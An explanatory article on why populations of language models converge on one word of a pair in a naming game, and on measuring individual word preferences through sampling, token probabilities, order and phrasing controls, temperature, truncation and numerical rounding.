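# Why a language model settles on one word of a pair: training data, tuning and decoding settings

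## The behaviour to be explained and the three usual explanations

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and uses those probabilities to choose the next word. When copies of one model interact and repeatedly choose between two words that would suit a task equally well, such as "her" and "his", they often end up using a single word, although one might expect them to use each about half the time. Copies of a different model may end up using the other word.

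In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had populations made up of copies of a single model play a coordination game with the word pair {her, his}. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: Alibaba's QwQ-32B (Qwen for short), Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". Before any play, single copies of the four models had nearly identical tendencies, so the cause of the split is hard to find in a single copy's first answer.

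### The naming game

The game, which researchers call the naming game, is older than language models. Luc Steels described a version in 1995. In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had human volunteers play it in a laboratory, and the volunteers settled on shared names without anyone imposing them.

In the version for language models, a program draws two copies at random from the population. Each picks a word without seeing the other's pick. If the words match, both copies gain 100 points; if they differ, both lose 50. Each copy then receives the other's word, and the program draws a new pair. Before every choice, a copy gets a text prompt with the rules and the aim of collecting as many points as possible. The prompt also includes a record of the copy's own words, its partners' words and the points from its last five rounds. This record is empty in the first round.

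The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a wider group, so a copy that has met five different partners gets a record that looks like five rounds against one opponent. The rules reward each copy only for matching its next partner, not for agreement across the population.

Some details of the prompt guard against misleading results. A model can favour an option just because of its place in a list, so the program shuffles the words each time. The prompt asks the model to predict Player 1's move as an outside observer, which makes safety training less likely to interfere with the answer. It also asks for the word before the reason, because writing out an argument first could influence the choice.

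### Agreement without a visible preference

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) introduced this set-up for language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Their standard group had 24 copies, which chose among ten letters of the alphabet. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama.

Most early meetings failed, as expected with ten letters and random partners. Then one letter became more common than the others and eventually dominated. Groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, agreed on a letter by round 15. A round is as many meetings as there are copies in the group. Groups of 200 Llama 3 copies also reached agreement, as did Llama 3 groups that chose from all 26 letters.

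The agreement was unsurprising, because players with no preference also reach it in a simple mathematical model of the game. In that model, every letter wins equally often over many runs. But when language models played, some letters won far more often than others, and the favoured letters differed from model to model.

The most obvious explanation is a preference that each copy has from the start, and in one test this was right. Given the whole alphabet and no history, single copies of Llama 3 overwhelmingly picked "A", and the groups settled on "A". When the list was ten letters without "A", single copies of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still had a significant skew, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no statistically detectable skew. Yet groups of all four models settled on some letters more often than others, including letters that single copies had been less likely to pick at first.

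To see more, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Ashery and colleagues give the raw counts in the supplement to their preprint:

| Model | Single copies choosing M, no history | Group runs ending on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 26 of 40 |
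| Llama 2 70B | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 36 of 40 |

Each percentage in the middle column is close enough to 50% that chance could easily explain the difference. Llama 3 is the clearest example. Its single copies picked M slightly less often than Q, but all 40 groups ended on M.

"Unbiased" is approximate here, because ten thousand trials cannot exclude a true lean of about one percentage point. In the simple mathematical model, a small constant lean is enough to bring groups to the favoured word, but the smallest lean the researchers simulated there was five percentage points, well above any in the table. A hidden lean of about one point is therefore a weak explanation for 40 wins out of 40.

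Ashery and colleagues instead attribute the imbalance to how copies choose once they have a history. A copy of Llama 3.1 repeated its word after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. Choices were still balanced overall in the second meeting, but by the third they tilted towards M.

The researchers also tested how hard it was to dislodge a winning word. They took groups that had already agreed and planted copies that always gave the rival word. In groups of 48 copies of Llama 3, one planted copy was enough to switch the group from Q to M, but switching it from M to Q took six. This counts against the idea that M won by luck in the early rounds, because M was harder to dislodge even when the groups started from complete agreement.

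### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One question is why a single copy of the model, with no history of play, leans towards one word of the pair. Its individual bias is the probability that it picks one word over the other at that point. Another question is why a group ends up using only one word. The collective bias is the share of runs that end in agreement on a given word. The strong word is the one a population usually settles on, and the weak word is the other.

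Groups tend to settle on one word partly because the rules reward matching and the copies respond sensibly to their records. One run ending on "her" is therefore no evidence of a preference for "her", just as one toss landing heads is no evidence of a loaded coin. Only a tally over many runs can reveal a collective bias, which may differ from the bias of individual copies. Flint and colleagues found populations that settled on the word their own members disfavoured.

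The usual explanations of a model's word choice (its training data, tuning and decoding settings) mainly explain individual bias. Using one of them to explain a group's behaviour also requires showing how the preference survives repeated play, or how play produces a preference that the individual models did not have.

### How a model produces a word

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, divides the making of a modern model into four stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce these penalties.

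Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with "his" 60 times in 100 and with "her" 40 times. If the model gives "his" the probability p and "her" the remainder, its average penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the proportions in its text, separately for each context. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

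Tuning covers the later stages of training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on the same kind of prediction, using example instructions and their answers. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses in which people or another model have chosen one over the other, and it becomes more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. A last stage rewards correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as sums and logic puzzles. Each stage changes the model's weights, so each can change how probable "her" is relative to "his".

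The finished network still does not output a word. It outputs a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

Here wᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of four candidate words whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word has a probability of 0.44 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27.

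Many systems also truncate the list of candidate tokens before they draw one at random. Raschka, in an explainer on sampling, describes the two common methods. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. If the leading token has a probability of 0.88 and the threshold is 0.80, top-p truncation can keep only that token, and its rival then never appears. Temperature and truncation make up the decoding settings. They act on the logits after the network has computed them and do not change the weights.

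### What each explanation predicts

The training-data explanation is that a model favours "his" because the word was more common in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he": a model trained on many such sentences may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. If a bias comes from the training data, the base model should already have it before any tuning. Across many word pairs, the size of the bias should rise and fall with the relative frequency of the two words in the training text. Models trained on similar text should also favour the same words, and many developers do use the same archives of web pages.

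It is hard to say which frequency matters. Pretraining fits proportions context by context, and the naming game gives the model only a list of two words and a table of points, with no sentence about a professor or anyone else. A plain count of "her" and "his" across the web may therefore not predict well what a model does with such a prompt. In the opening case, shared training text would be consistent with single copies of the four models starting out nearly alike, but it doesn't obviously explain why their populations then diverge.

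If tuning is responsible, a tuned model should have a stronger bias than its base model, or a bias where the base model had none. Models from different companies could also favour different words despite similar pretraining text, because each company tunes on its own examples and ratings. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base and tuned models on a related task, picking numbers from a range. In all 15 usable pairs, the choices became less uniform after instruction tuning. A less uniform spread over a hundred numbers does not establish how tuning affects a choice between two pronouns.

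The decoding explanation puts the cause outside the network. A model might have only a mild preference, which a low temperature or a tight truncation rule turns into something close to a fixed habit. The bias should then shrink when one raises the temperature and switches truncation off. For two words the formula above gives a sharper prediction, since the ratio of their probabilities reduces to

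P(her) / P(his) = exp((w_her − w_his) / T)

If the two logits are equal, the ratio is 1 at every temperature. If they are unequal, temperature changes the size of the gap but not its direction because, as Raschka points out, dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their ranking. Temperature can therefore exaggerate a preference in a single choice but cannot create or reverse one. It also cannot alone explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama populations, because Flint and colleagues ran all four models at the same temperature, 0.5.

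These explanations do not exclude one another. Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 0.52 after pretraining, and tuning raises it to 0.70. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and the model writes "her" about 84% of the time. Someone who saw only the output could attribute the preference to any one of the three and be partly right.

Flint and colleagues suggest that individual bias may reflect statistical regularities in the pretraining data. They add that tuning and the framing of the prompt probably play a role as well, and call the contributions "difficult to disentangle" in their setting. They list prompt framing instead of decoding settings, the usual third explanation. Models may also draw on descriptions of such games in their training text, though researchers dispute this.

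Much of the difficulty comes from the experiment's design. All four models had already been tuned, and the main runs used one prompt design and one temperature, so every measured preference reflected all these influences together. Separating them requires comparisons that change only one thing, such as testing the same model before and after tuning, and a measure of preference sensitive enough to detect the difference.

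## Measuring a preference between two words

Separating the explanations first requires a good measure of individual bias. A researcher can give a model the same prompt many times and count how often it answers "her", or read the probability of "her" from the model's output scores. Counting works with any model. Reading the probability gives an exact figure for a given prompt, but requires access to the scores and some care over what counts as an answer.

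### Counting answers

Suppose a model writes "her" with probability p, and a researcher collects n answers, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The share of "her" in the sample will differ from p by chance. In about 95% of such samples the difference is no larger than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured over n samples is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points either way. A model with no preference could easily write "her" 58 times in 100, and a model that writes "her" 65% of the time could do so about as easily.

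A margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 384 answers, since 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 384. A margin of 1 point requires about 9,600, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Earlier studies of how models pick random numbers typically made about 100 calls per configuration, according to the paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. That is enough to detect that a model nearly always writes "his", but not that it favors the word 55 to 45.

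For some models, counting answers is the only option. Anyone who can download a model's weights can read all its scores, but a company that keeps the weights private decides which scores users can see. Flint and colleagues could read GPT-4o's scores through OpenAI's interface, but GPT-6 and later models do not support requests for token probabilities, according to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for connecting programs to language models. The toolkit removes such a request and returns a warning, so an old script may keep collecting answers without the probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* also warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

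### Reading the probabilities

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari computed how likely a model was to answer with each whole number in a range, without drawing any samples. The same method works for a word pair. The probability of a word is

P(word) = Σᵥ [ Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is one way of spelling the word in tokens, and vᵢ is the i-th token of that spelling. The calculation has five steps.

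1. Write a prompt that asks for the word alone, so that the answer begins at a known position.
2. List the spellings of each word. Most tokenisers have separate tokens for "her" with and without a space in front, and the two can have very different probabilities. Ansari scored both forms of every number. Words can also begin with a capital letter, so "Her" and "His" belong on the list too.
3. Run the model on the prompt plus each spelling, and multiply the probabilities of the spelling's tokens. If a word splits into two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.95, the product is 0.285.
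4. Multiply by the probability that the model stops there. Ansari counted end-of-text and end-of-turn markers as stopping, along with line breaks. Without this step the answers overlap: an answer of 17 can begin with the token for 1, and "hers" can begin with the token for "her".
5. Add up the results for each word. The total for both words, which Ansari calls the valid mass, is the probability that the model gives a proper answer at all. P(her) divided by the valid mass is the individual bias towards "her".

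Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the capitalised forms are too rare to matter:

| Spelling | Probability of the token | Probability of stopping after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her", no space | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| "her", space in front | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| "his", no space | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| "his", space in front | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Each word has a total probability of 0.40. The valid mass is 0.80 and the individual bias is 0.5, so this model has no preference. Scoring only the forms without a space would have given 0.36 for "her" and 0.18 for the other word. The model would then have seemed to favour "her" two to one, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake.

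The calculation also takes little compute. This pair requires four short runs of the model, or 400 if one repeats the measurement with 50 phrasings, each in both orders.

#### How much of the output is a valid answer

A low valid mass makes the individual bias hard to interpret. If a model gives "her" a probability of 0.0002 and "his" 0.0001, the ratio is two to one, but the model almost always writes something else. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* therefore excludes every case with a valid mass below 0.10 from its main comparisons. One excluded model, the base version of Mistral-7B, would otherwise have ranked as the least biased, based only on the 2.7% of its output that was a bare number.

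The stopping rule can also discard real choices. The tuned version of Mistral-7B often began its answer with a digit (for a range of 1 to 5, "3" had a probability of 0.797) but almost never stopped after the number, so its valid mass was close to zero. A model that answers "her, because it comes first" has plainly chosen, but the rule would discard its answer too. In that case it is better to change the prompt, or to count a comma or full stop as an ending for both words.

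Flint and colleagues avoid the problem with a fixed answer template. They read the logits of the two words at the answer position and apply softmax to those two alone. This is simpler than Ansari's method and does not require the model to stop after the word. But the two probabilities always add up to 1, so they don't show how often the model would have written something else.

#### Checking the calculation against samples

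Ansari compared the computed values with 5,000 sampled answers from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to pick a number from 1 to 30. The computed valid mass was 0.150, and the sampled value was 0.144. The most likely number was 15 by both methods, with a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Sampling error can explain both differences. The check covers only one model and one type of prompt, and a tokeniser that splits words differently could cause errors elsewhere. The method also omits unusual spellings, such as a word broken into more tokens than necessary, so the computed probability of each word is a lower bound.

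Flint and colleagues checked the probabilities they had read from Phi-4 for the pair {his, her}. They sampled 1,000 answers for each of the 64 possible records of three past rounds and compared each word's share of the answers with its probability. The difference was significant at the 5% level in four of the 64 cases, and chance alone would produce about three. The favoured word did not change in any of the four.

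### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so its first token is not a candidate word. With default settings, Qwen3-0.6B begins with a marker that opens its reasoning. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, that marker had a probability of 0.99965, and the valid answers together had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ at the same position.

Ansari's solution was to close the reasoning block in the prompt, which makes the model answer immediately. This measures the model in a mode that most of its users never see, and the results may not hold when it reasons. To measure the default mode, one would have to allow for every chain of thought r that the model might write:

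P(her) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(her | prompt, r)

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to list, so part of the measurement has to be a sample. One can let the model reason a few hundred times and count the answers. If the scores are available, one can read the probability of "her" after each chain and average the results. The average usually has a smaller error than the count, because its only randomness comes from which chains the model wrote.

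Even with the reasoning block closed, a model may not answer immediately. Qwen3-0.6B began with "Sure" 41% of the time. Ansari therefore also ran the tuned models with the opening of the reply already filled in as "Answer: ", so that a number had to come next. A measured preference can depend on the prompt format as well as the model. For numbers from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B chose 12 with probability 0.81 when it could open its reply freely, and 15 with probability 0.99 when the opening was filled in.

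### Order of presentation and labels

A model that often picks the first option will seem to prefer "her" if the prompt always lists "her" first. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be by having five models choose between two first names, two numbers or two fictional cities. The researchers formed 200 name pairs from the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census, using each name in exactly two pairs. They presented every pair in both orders with each of 50 phrasings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. They ran the models at a temperature of 1 with their default reasoning settings and counted the answers.

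The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model chose the option presented first:

| Model | Names | Numbers | Fictional cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% | 39% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the strongest position effect with names and almost none with cities. GPT-5 Mini chose the first and second names about equally often but tended to choose the second of two cities. A researcher who wants to correct for a model's position effect therefore needs to measure it separately for each kind of word pair.

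The 82% figure also limits how much the names themselves could have mattered. A model that picks the same name in both orders picks the first-presented name in one of the two comparisons, a rate of 50%. To reach 82%, Claude Haiku 4.5 must have picked the first-presented name in both orders at least 64% of the time.

Asking in both orders makes it possible to separate the word from its position. The calculation is simplest with log-odds, the logarithm of one word's probability divided by the other's, which is zero when there is no preference. Let L₁ be the log-odds of "her" against "his" when "her" comes first, and L₂ the log-odds when it comes second. If word and position contribute independently to the log-odds, then

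effect of the word = (L₁ + L₂) / 2
effect of coming first = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

Suppose a model picks "her" 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the effect of the word, so the model would pick "her" 71% of the time if position had no effect. Half their difference, 1.30, is the effect of coming first, so the model would pick the first of two equally attractive words 79% of the time.

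The average of 90% and 40% is 65%, which is how often the model writes "her" when the order is random. This is the relevant figure for the naming game, where the program shuffles the words before each choice. But a model that always picks the first word will average 50% for every pair, and so will a model that has no preference in either order. The result for each order is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

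Labels can cause a similar problem. If the prompt offers "A: her" and "B: his" and asks for a letter, the answer combines any preference between the words with any preference between the letters. Llama 3, for example, prefers "A". Blumer and colleagues avoided this by showing the two options in brackets without labels and asking the model to reply with the one it chose. If a task needs labels, each word should appear equally often under each label and in each position, which takes four versions of the prompt.

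### Wording of the question

Blumer and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They then estimated how much of the variation in the models' choices came from the phrasing, the particular pair and noise. Phrasing accounted for between 1.3% and 19.5% of the variation. The highest figure was for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it chose between numbers, compared with 6.7% when it chose between names. Gemini 3 Flash was the least sensitive to phrasing, and its differences between phrasings for names and numbers were small enough that they could be due to chance.

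Some effects of rewording the question make sense. When asked which of two names it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically first one, because the question can reasonably be read as being about sorting. Other effects are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was also an occasional outlier, although it seems to mean the same as the original question.

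A model can answer a question consistently even when the question doesn't measure preference. In a related test, the researchers found the single ranking of the options that best fitted a model's choices, then counted the choices that contradicted it. With numbers, only 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the model was asked which to "put first", compared with a third when it was asked which it would "personally fancy". Sorting numbers has a definite answer, so the "put first" question produced more consistent choices.

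The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model favours the first or second option. Commands such as "Please indicate" tended to push Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the first option, while questions with a phrase inserted in the middle may have pushed it towards the second. Each phrasing should therefore appear in both orders. If half the phrasings always list "her" first and the other half always list "his" first, an effect of the phrasing could be mistaken for a preference between the words.

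Even with exact probabilities, the measured preference is uncertain because results vary between phrasings. If results for one word pair vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 50 phrasings has a margin of error of about 3 points. Fifty paraphrases of one question also cover only a small part of the ways someone might ask a model to choose.

### When a model counts as neutral

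A model is unlikely to give two words exactly equal probabilities, so a study needs a threshold for calling it neutral. Flint and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They call a model neutral if, when the record of play is empty, the distance between its probabilities for the two words and an even split is less than 0.005.

The documentation of SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, defines the distance between p and q as

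√( (D(p ‖ m) + D(q ‖ m)) / 2 )

Here m is the average of p and q, and D(p ‖ m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) over the options. For two words with probabilities 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, compared with an even split, the formula gives about d / √2 when d is small and the logarithms are natural. At the threshold of 0.005, d is about 0.007 with natural logarithms and 0.006 with base-2 logarithms. A model can therefore count as neutral while giving one word a probability of up to about 0.507, or 0.506 if the logarithms are base 2.

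This is a strict test. Flint and colleagues apply it to probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, which roughly doubles a small lean, so a model at the limit would favour its word by less than half a percentage point at a temperature of 1. Counting answers could hardly detect such a lean, because it would take almost 20,000 answers to reduce the margin of error even to the larger threshold, 0.7 percentage points.

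The precision applies to one prompt only. With different wording, the same model could lean by much more than 0.7 points. Flint and colleagues warn that biases measured in their bare coordination task may differ from those in a more natural conversation. To explain how a population behaves in the naming game, one should therefore measure individual bias with the game's own prompt and an empty record, because a general question about which word the model prefers may give a different answer.

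## Checking the decoding settings

Decoding settings are the easiest of the usual explanations to check, because one can calculate most of their effect without running the model again. If each word of the pair is a single token, the probabilities from one reading at a temperature of 1, with truncation off, are enough to calculate what the model will do at every other setting. Multi-token words and nearly tied pairs need more care.

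### Temperature and a choice between two words

Let L be the log-odds of "her" against "his" at T = 1, which is the difference between the two logits. Temperature divides that difference by T:

log-odds at temperature T = L / T

P(her) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T))

The sign of L stays the same, so only the size of the preference changes. A 60% preference has log-odds of log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405, and a 52% preference has log-odds of 0.080. The formula gives these probabilities for the favoured word:

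| Temperature | 60% preference at T = 1 | 52% preference at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 69% |

Someone who saw only answers at T = 0.1 might conclude that the first model is almost certain about its word, even though its underlying preference is three to two. The formula can also be reversed. Flint and colleagues ran their models at 0.5, so halving their log-odds gives the preference at a temperature of 1.

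A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs instead take the most likely token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. A word with a 50.1% probability is then chosen 100% of the time.

### How truncation deletes a word

Suppose "her" has a probability of 96% and "his" has 4%. With a top-p of 0.95, "her" reaches the threshold alone, so the program discards "his" and rescales "her" to 100%. If "her" had 94% and "his" had 6%, the program would need both words to reach the threshold, so it would keep both and leave their probabilities unchanged.

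When the two words hold all the probability, a top-p of 0.95 can shift the result by at most five percentage points. A low temperature combined with top-p has a larger effect. If the program applies temperature first, a word with 18% at T = 1 has 4.6% at T = 0.5, and top-p then removes it.

Truncation can also matter more when tokens outside the pair are likely. For example, if "her" has a probability of 48%, "Sure" has 48% and "his" has 4%, then "her" and "Sure" together pass the threshold, and truncation removes "his". The share of "her" among valid answers rises from 92% to 100%.

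Truncation removes the least likely tokens first, so it cannot turn the weaker of two single-token words into the favourite.

### When the favourite can change

Changing the temperature doesn't change which of two tokens is more likely at a given step. But it can change which of two words is more likely if one has several tokens, because the program applies temperature at each step.

Suppose word A is one token with a probability of 0.40, and word B is two tokens. B's first token has a probability of 0.60, and its second has a probability of 0.60 given the first. B's total probability is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so sampling at T = 1 produces A slightly more often. But greedy decoding produces B every time, because B's first token is more probable than A and its second token is then the most probable continuation.

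Sampling at a lower temperature can produce the same change as greedy decoding. If the remaining 0.40 at the second step belongs to a single other token, B overtakes A when the temperature falls below about 0.84, and at T = 0.5 the model writes B 48% of the time and A 31%.

"Her" and "his" are usually single tokens, but different spellings can cause a similar change. In the earlier invented example, "her" had a token probability of 0.40 without a leading space and 0.05 with one, while "his" had 0.20 and 0.25. Each word totals 0.45, so the model is neutral at T = 1. Leaving the stopping step aside, "her" gets 61% of the choices between the two words at T = 0.5 and 99% at T = 0.1, because a low temperature favors the word with the single most likely spelling. At T = 2, "his" leads slightly with 53%.

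It is therefore a mistake to add up a word's probability at T = 1 and then apply the two-word formula to the total. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* avoids this by recalculating the probabilities at every token position for each temperature and truncation rule. The formula is exact for Flint and colleagues' measurements, which compare one token for each word at a fixed position.

### Near-ties and rounding

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but when two logits are almost equal, the choice can depend on the machine, because computers store logits with limited precision. Two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, round differently. For values near 20, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125, while FP16 can store multiples of about 0.016.

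Suppose the exact logits are 20.03 for "her" and 20.05 for "his". FP16 keeps them distinct, so greedy decoding always picks "his". BF16 rounds both to 20, so the program has to break the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as the order of the tokens in its vocabulary, and might always pick "her". The model has almost no preference, since sampling from the unrounded logits at T = 1 would give "his" only 50.5% of the time. But two researchers using different formats could report opposite and apparently absolute preferences.

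*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the two formats on identical hardware. Du, Khan and colleagues gave 100 school-level maths problems to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and used greedy decoding throughout. The two formats gave different outputs on 59 problems. Where the outputs first diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. In comparison cases where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

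A maths solution contains many tokens, and one early difference can alter everything after it. A one-word answer has far fewer chances to change, so the 59% figure doesn't show how often rounding will change the choice between two words. The gap between the words' probabilities is a better guide, because rounding can change the answer when the probabilities are nearly equal, as they are for the letters Q and M in Llama 3. Researchers often choose such pairs on purpose.

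The order of additions matters too, because rounding after each step can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast serving software chooses the order based on the shape of the calculation. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer at temperature zero when the system processes it alongside other requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of graphics processors could also change the output. The probability of the top token varied most in BF16 and hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

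Low temperatures magnify rounding errors as well as real preferences. If the logits are equal and rounding shifts one of them by 0.06, the split at T = 1 becomes 51.5 to 48.5, which few experiments could detect. At T = 0.1 it becomes 65 to 35.

### Number choices under 29 settings

Ansari's study of number choices provides the most detailed evidence on decoding. Ansari combined seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2 with four truncation settings: none, top-p of 0.95, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 40. Adding greedy decoding made 29 configurations, and one set of stored logits was enough to calculate the results for all of them.

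The study measures unevenness with total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. For two words, this is how far the preferred word's probability is above 50%, so a 60% preference has a total variation distance of 0.10.

For numbers from 1 to 30 at T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 increased this distance by a median of 0.035 and never by more than 0.082. The probability of the favourite number typically rose by a factor of 1.04. The models' distributions were already uneven before truncation, so truncation cannot have been the main source of their favourites. The result fits the arithmetic for two words, since a top-p of 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at any one step.

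The largest effect came from Qwen3-0.6B at T = 0.7. On a computer with an Nvidia graphics card, truncation raised the probability of the model's most probable number from 0.579 to 0.799 and left 5 of the 30 numbers available. On a Mac Mini, truncation raised it from 0.581 to 0.683 and left 11. The probabilities on the two machines were close before truncation, but tiny differences near the cutoff changed which numbers truncation kept.

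Valid answers held only about 15% of the probability in this case, which probably contributed, since discarding even a few per cent of the total output could remove a large part of them. At T = 1 the same truncation had little effect. The favourite's probability rose from 0.358 to 0.378, and 21 numbers remained on both machines. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 had a larger effect here than truncation did at either temperature on the Mac.

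Across 3,715 comparisons that involved random sampling, the favourite number was the same on both machines 96.2% of the time. Agreement was lowest at T = 0.1, at 93.2%, and highest at T = 0.8, at 97.8%. With greedy decoding, the number was the same in 117 of 125 cases. The machines differed in number format, hardware and software, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. It suggests that a surprising result obtained at a low temperature is worth repeating on a second system.

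### Preferences between names and numbers

Blumer and colleagues repeated their comparisons of names and numbers at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1 for three models. Most of the general preferences they measured hardly changed:

| Model and preference | T = 0.1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, larger number | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger number | 73% | 73% | 78% |
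| Claude Haiku 4.5, larger number | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, name starting with a vowel | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, name presented first | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The last row shows that lowering the temperature did not reduce Claude Haiku 4.5's strong position effect. The largest changes in the full results were in the preference for larger numbers, which was four or five points weaker at 0.7 than at 1 for two of the models, although simple sharpening would have made it stronger.

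These figures are consistent with the two-word formula because each is an average over many pairs and phrasings. If the model had favoured the larger number 70 to 30 in every comparison at T = 1, it would have chosen the larger number almost every time at T = 0.1. The averages could have stayed stable because the model's choice for each pair and phrasing was already nearly fixed at T = 1, with the larger number winning about 70% of the pairs. Lowering the temperature could also have strengthened some preferences for larger numbers and others for smaller ones, leaving the average almost unchanged. An average over many pairs is therefore a poor guide to how temperature affects one pair.

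### A game that rewards unpredictability

In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player who always chooses the same action is easy to beat. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave this game to three models with downloadable weights and told them to reply immediately with a letter for their action. Foster varied the prizes, letters and order of presentation to make 216 versions of the prompt, and collected 40 valid answers to each at every temperature with truncation off.

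The table shows how often, on average, a model chose whichever action was less common in its answers to a given prompt:

| Temperature | Qwen3.8 27B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 18.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 23.6% | 33.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| 1.25 | 31.4% | – | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 6.9% |

The gaps are temperatures at which too many answers were invalid, or which Foster skipped because a lower one had already failed. Even a fair coin would score about 44% on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often than the other in 40 tosses.

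All three models became less predictable as the temperature rose, but by very different amounts. Qwen3.8 gave the same action at least 95% of the time for 122 of the 216 prompts at a temperature of 0.25, but for only two at 1.25. Gemma 4 was still that consistent for 152 prompts at 1.5. It also usually chose the first action listed, doing so 79% of the time at the lowest temperature and 78% at the highest.

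The letters themselves affected Nemotron's choices. At a temperature of 1, when choosing between W and Z, it picked W only 26% of the time, although Foster had assigned each letter equally often to each action and position.

A second task removed the opponent and told the model to choose one named letter with a given probability and the other letter the rest of the time. Nemotron favoured the named letter regardless of the probability. When told to choose that letter 1% of the time, it did so in 56% of its immediate answers at T = 1. Across all the tasks with unequal probabilities, it chose the less likely letter about 37% of the time at every temperature from 0.25 to 1, instead of the 17% the instructions called for. Temperature probably had opposing effects here, because lowering it strengthens the preference for the named letter, which increases errors when that letter should be rare and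 reduces them when it should be common.

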